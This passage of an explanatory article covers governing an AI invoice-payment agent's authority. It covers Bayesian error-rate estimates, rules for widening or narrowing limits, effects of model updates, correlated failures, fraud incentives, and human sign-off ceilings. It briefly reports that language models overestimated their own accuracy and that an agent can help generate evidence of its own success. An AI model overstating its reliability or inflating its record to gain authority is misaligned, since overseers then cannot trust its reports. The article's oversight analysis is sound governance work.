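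The risk measure, Belief-at-Risk, is H × (1 + D) × C. H is the uncertainty of the belief on a scale from 0 to 1, D is how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 per cent in a calm market and 10 per cent in a turbulent one. If the belief had been steady at 80 per cent, its move to 58 per cent raises Belief-at-Risk from about 0.020 to 0.054.

Belief-at-Risk is the product of three parts, one of which is uncertainty, so it would be zero for an organisation that was certain of turbulence, however large the expected loss. Dixon allows for other formulas, and the model also penalises operational risk separately, but a company that relied on Belief-at-Risk alone could overlook a severe loss that it fully expected.

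The model chooses α from a small set of values to maximise expected returns over time, minus four penalties:

- the operational risk of the decision
- α multiplied by Belief-at-Risk
- the squared distance from the reference recommendation
- the cost of intervening

The organisation sets the size of each penalty, which is how its risk appetite enters the calculation.

### What the tests found

Dixon tested the rule on simulated markets and on historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. The tests did not use a live AI system. The table shows average annual growth over 500 simulations of each kind of AI.

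| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule gives up almost three percentage points of growth when the AI is perfect, but avoids most of the damage when the AI fails. With the fragile AI, the portfolio's worst fall in value averaged 12.5 per cent under the rule and 34.8 per cent under the AI alone.

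Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones: a fixed weight, a threshold on the AI's stated confidence, past reliability alone, Bayesian shrinkage towards the reference process, and a rule in the style of SR 11-7, the old American guidance on model validation. Dixon's rule had the highest governance score for fragile, improving and high-quality AI. With improving AI, it scored 0.0557 and the next-best rule scored 0.0077. When the AI was persistently poor, shrinkage had the highest score by a narrow margin.

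However, Dixon's rule has an advantage on the governance score because it is built to maximise much the same things that the score measures. On investment performance alone, the rule's average rank among the six was 3.00, the same as the simple confidence threshold's.

In Dixon's test on historical data, the rule raised the AI's weight from 0.262 to 0.761 as the AI's evidence and recommendations moved from degraded to original quality, as intended. Over the same range, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.540 to −0.077. Dixon presents the exercise as a test of how the rule behaves, not of whether it makes money, and it does show that the rule responds to the quality of evidence as Dixon defines it. But giving the AI more authority coincided with much worse results, which is a problem because organisations delegate to get better ones.

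The model stores the belief, the risk measure, the weight and the decision at every step, which provides a useful audit trail. But it does not include a risk owner, and it changes the AI's authority without anyone signing off on the change.

### When is unreviewed payment worthwhile?

The invoice company can use a simpler rule. The example below is invented and does not come from Dixon's paper.

Suppose the company is still running version 1 and is considering version 2's limit of €5,000. Clerks already check the 700 invoices a month between €1,000 and €5,000, so the company can measure the agent's errors on them before it raises the limit. A review costs €2, and an undetected error costs €400 on average, after recoveries.

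DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is no more than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. Here, review costs 2 and an error costs 400, so the agent should pay without review only if its chance of error is at most 0.5 per cent.

The agent should not supply the estimate itself. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

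The company can describe its belief about the error rate with a beta distribution, whose two numbers act as counts of errors and correct invoices. It starts cautiously with Beta(1, 19), as if it had already seen one error in 20 invoices. Each error then adds one to the first number, and each correct invoice adds one to the second. After 1,000 checks with two errors, the belief is Beta(3, 1017), with a mean of 3 ÷ 1,020, or 0.29 per cent. The company can then be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is no higher than about 0.62 per cent, which is called the 95 per cent upper bound.

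| Invoices checked | Errors | Belief | Mean | 95% upper bound | Rule using the mean | Cautious rule using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 14.6% | Keep reviewing | Keep reviewing |
| 500 | 1 | Beta(2, 518) | 0.38% | 0.91% | Widen | Keep reviewing |
| 1,000 | 2 | Beta(3, 1017) | 0.29% | 0.62% | Widen | Keep reviewing |
| 1,240 | 2 | Beta(3, 1257) | 0.24% | Just under 0.5% | Widen | Widen |

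After 1,000 checks the two rules give different results. A company that cares only about average cost should follow the rule based on the mean. It expects to lose €1.18 an invoice to errors and save €2 on review, a net gain of 82 cents. But there is about a 12 per cent chance that the true error rate is above 0.5 per cent.

The cautious rule costs little in this case. If the next 240 invoices contain no errors, it will also widen the agent's authority, after a delay of about seven working days that costs the company roughly €200. One more error would raise the number of extra checks from 240 to about 530. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim of reliability.

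The starting belief matters less than it may seem. If the company had begun by expecting one error in 200 invoices instead of one in 20, the upper bound after 1,000 checks would still be 0.52 per cent.

The company could also choose a limit between €1,000 and €5,000. Invoices in this range average €2,500, so a €400 loss is 16 per cent of the average invoice. If that percentage and the error rate are the same for invoices of every size, the rule using the mean supports a limit of €4,250, and the cautious rule supports a limit of about €2,000. A modest first increase may be easier to justify than a jump to €5,000.

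All this assumes the clerks catch every error. If they catch only half, the 1,000 invoices probably contained four errors, and the mean would be 0.49 per cent, almost at the threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends planting errors periodically to test reviewers, as the invoice company already does with its morning check.

### Thresholds for widening and narrowing

A company that updates its belief every day also needs to keep the agent's authority from changing with every small update. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule with different thresholds for raising and lowering authority. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into a score that maps to six levels of authority. The agent moves up one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. A fall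 of more than 0.10 between two readings narrows its authority immediately.

In 100 simulated histories with a sudden failure, this rule narrowed authority immediately, while a rule that required three readings to either narrow or restore authority took two intervals longer. This rule also restored authority sooner after recovery, taking 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1.

This rule fails when the score declines gradually. If the score slips from 0.70 to 0.30 in ten steps of 0.04, no single fall exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps the authority it had at 0.70. When Shihab and colleagues spread the failure over 5 to 20 intervals, authority stayed higher than the score justified for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals of degradation, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule.

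Measuring from the last approval fixes this, as it does for the monthly count of mismatches. The invoice company could return to review whenever the mean error rate since approval rises above 0.5 per cent, however slowly.

### When the model changes

The 1,000 checked invoices are evidence about the model that processed them. If the vendor replaces that model, the company no longer knows how far that evidence applies to the new one.

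A newer model can do worse at a task even when it is more capable in general. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive models the same instructions for rating how well a text answers a search query. On one set of queries, GPT-4o Mini matched the human rating in 55.8 per cent of cases and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, in 35.6 per cent. Their measure of ratings that went from right to wrong was 28.0 per cent for that update and 2.3 per cent for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A company therefore can't assume that every update is equally disruptive.

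A new model can also be better on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these "negative flips" and find no single warning sign that predicts them across all tasks and updates. The invoice agent's new model might read scans better but start misreading one supplier's credit notes as bills.

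When an agent's model changes, the strictest response is to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after fresh validation, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes. This is safe but wasteful if the update is minor.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars, suggests a way to keep some of the old evidence. Its example is a car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so this ratio is only an illustration for the invoice agent.

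If the company nevertheless counted each old invoice as 0.12 of a new one, its belief would have a mean of 1.24 ÷ 140, or 0.89 per cent. Even under the rule using the mean, the larger invoices would then go back to the clerks until the new model had handled about 110 invoices without error.

This only works if the company knows that the model has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe providers that update hosted models without changing the name or version that customers see. In one of their own small tests, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next day. They propose holding back an update until it passes the customer's own tests. If a provider doesn't let customers delay an update, the company can still run a fixed set of old invoices through the agent every night. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring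 the share of cases in which the outcome changes, for example from "escalate" to "pay". A change may be an improvement, so somebody has to look at each one.

### Rare losses and errors with one cause

The beta calculation treats each invoice as an independent test. But a faulty matching rule can get every invoice wrong for a day, and 1,000 invoices cover only 29 working days. If such a failure happens on one working day in 500, the company had a 94 per cent chance of seeing none in that time.

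The failure would still be the largest cost. A day's larger invoices are 35 payments averaging €2,500, or €87,500. If all of that were lost, the loss spread over 500 days would average €5 an invoice, which is more than twice the cost of review and well above the €1.18 calculated earlier for errors.

Counting days instead of invoices gives a more realistic estimate. After 29 days with no whole-day failure, the company can't rule out, at the 95 per cent level, a failure rate as high as one day in ten. It would need several years of days without such a failure to establish a rate of one in 500, so it should instead limit the damage with a control such as the overnight hold.

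On the same problem in software reliability, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. But in a simulation in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a Bayesian rule that wrongly assumed independence still had a slightly lower total cost than a tuned fixed rule (0.158 against 0.166), though the simulation did not include a fault that makes every decision wrong for a day.

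Errors can also spread. If the agent wrongly accepts a higher price from a supplier, it may treat that price as normal on later invoices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this to the comparison of review and error costs, so that each error does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. With the invoice company's costs and the strength of spread used in that work's illustration, the cheapest policy is to leave only about 23 per cent of the larger invoices unreviewed. The strength of spread is an assumption, but the formula shows that reviewing only some actions can cost less than reviewing all or none.

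The company will learn more from its errors if it records them in detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which don't distinguish types of failure can make software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. The two errors in the example could be two overpayments of €20 or two payments to a fraudster. The log should record each error's type, cause and amount, and the model version.

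### Harder invoices after the limit rises

The company collected its evidence while clerks were reading every invoice above €1,000. Once the agent can pay invoices of up to €5,000 alone, dishonest suppliers have a reason to send invoices for €4,900. The invoices will then be harder for the agent to judge correctly, even if the agent is no worse than before.

Very little fraud is enough to cancel the benefit. Reviewing 700 invoices costs €1,400 a month. One forged €4,500 invoice every three months, which a clerk would have caught, costs €1,500 a month.

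Raising the limit also stops the company from collecting evidence, because clerks no longer check the invoices that the agent now pays. The company can keep checking a sample of them. A 10 per cent sample would cost €140 a month and cover 70 invoices, so checking another 1,000 would take more than 14 months. The company would do better to raise the limit in steps, for example from €1,000 to €2,000, and check a larger share at first. The sample has to be random, and neither the agent nor the suppliers should be able to tell which invoices are in it.

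### Why a manager should still decide

A rule can process evidence more consistently than a person. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier findings that a few visible errors can reduce trust in an algorithm by more than Bayesian updating would justify. A manager who has just apologised to a supplier for an agent's mistake may cut the agent's limit without good statistical reason, and one who is short of clerks may raise it too soon.

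But the rule depends on judgements that more invoices can't settle. Someone has to decide that an error costs €400, that 95 per cent confidence is enough, and that last month's model update was minor. As with model validation, an agent's accuracy in matching invoices does not justify letting it edit bank details.

Weber and Taneja automate reductions in autonomy, but allow an increase only if a human authorisation is recorded and the correction rate is low and falling. Their small pilot measured the quality of an AI system's answers and did not test these rules. The invoice company's figures support treating increases and reductions differently, since a delay in widening the agent's authority costs a few hundred euros, while a delay in narrowing it could cost €87,500 in a day.

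Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a fixed ceiling to an agent's authority. Authority may rise and fall with performance below the ceiling, but only a new grant from a person can raise the ceiling. One of their reasons is that an agent often helps to produce the evidence of its own success, and should not be able to earn unlimited authority that way. They also let the person specify in advance which changes the grant survives. A switch of model, a new tool or a new phase of the task suspends the grant unless it is on that list, even if the agent asks to do something small.

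For the invoice agent, the company could set the ceiling at €5,000 and let software lower the limit at any time. When the upper bound falls below 0.5 per cent, the software would propose re-authorisation to the authorising manager, listing the number of checks, the types of error, the model version and the results of the planted errors. The head of operations could then raise the limit with the head of finance's signature. If they depart from the rule in either direction, they should write down why, so the next reviewer can tell whether they knew something the invoices didn't show.
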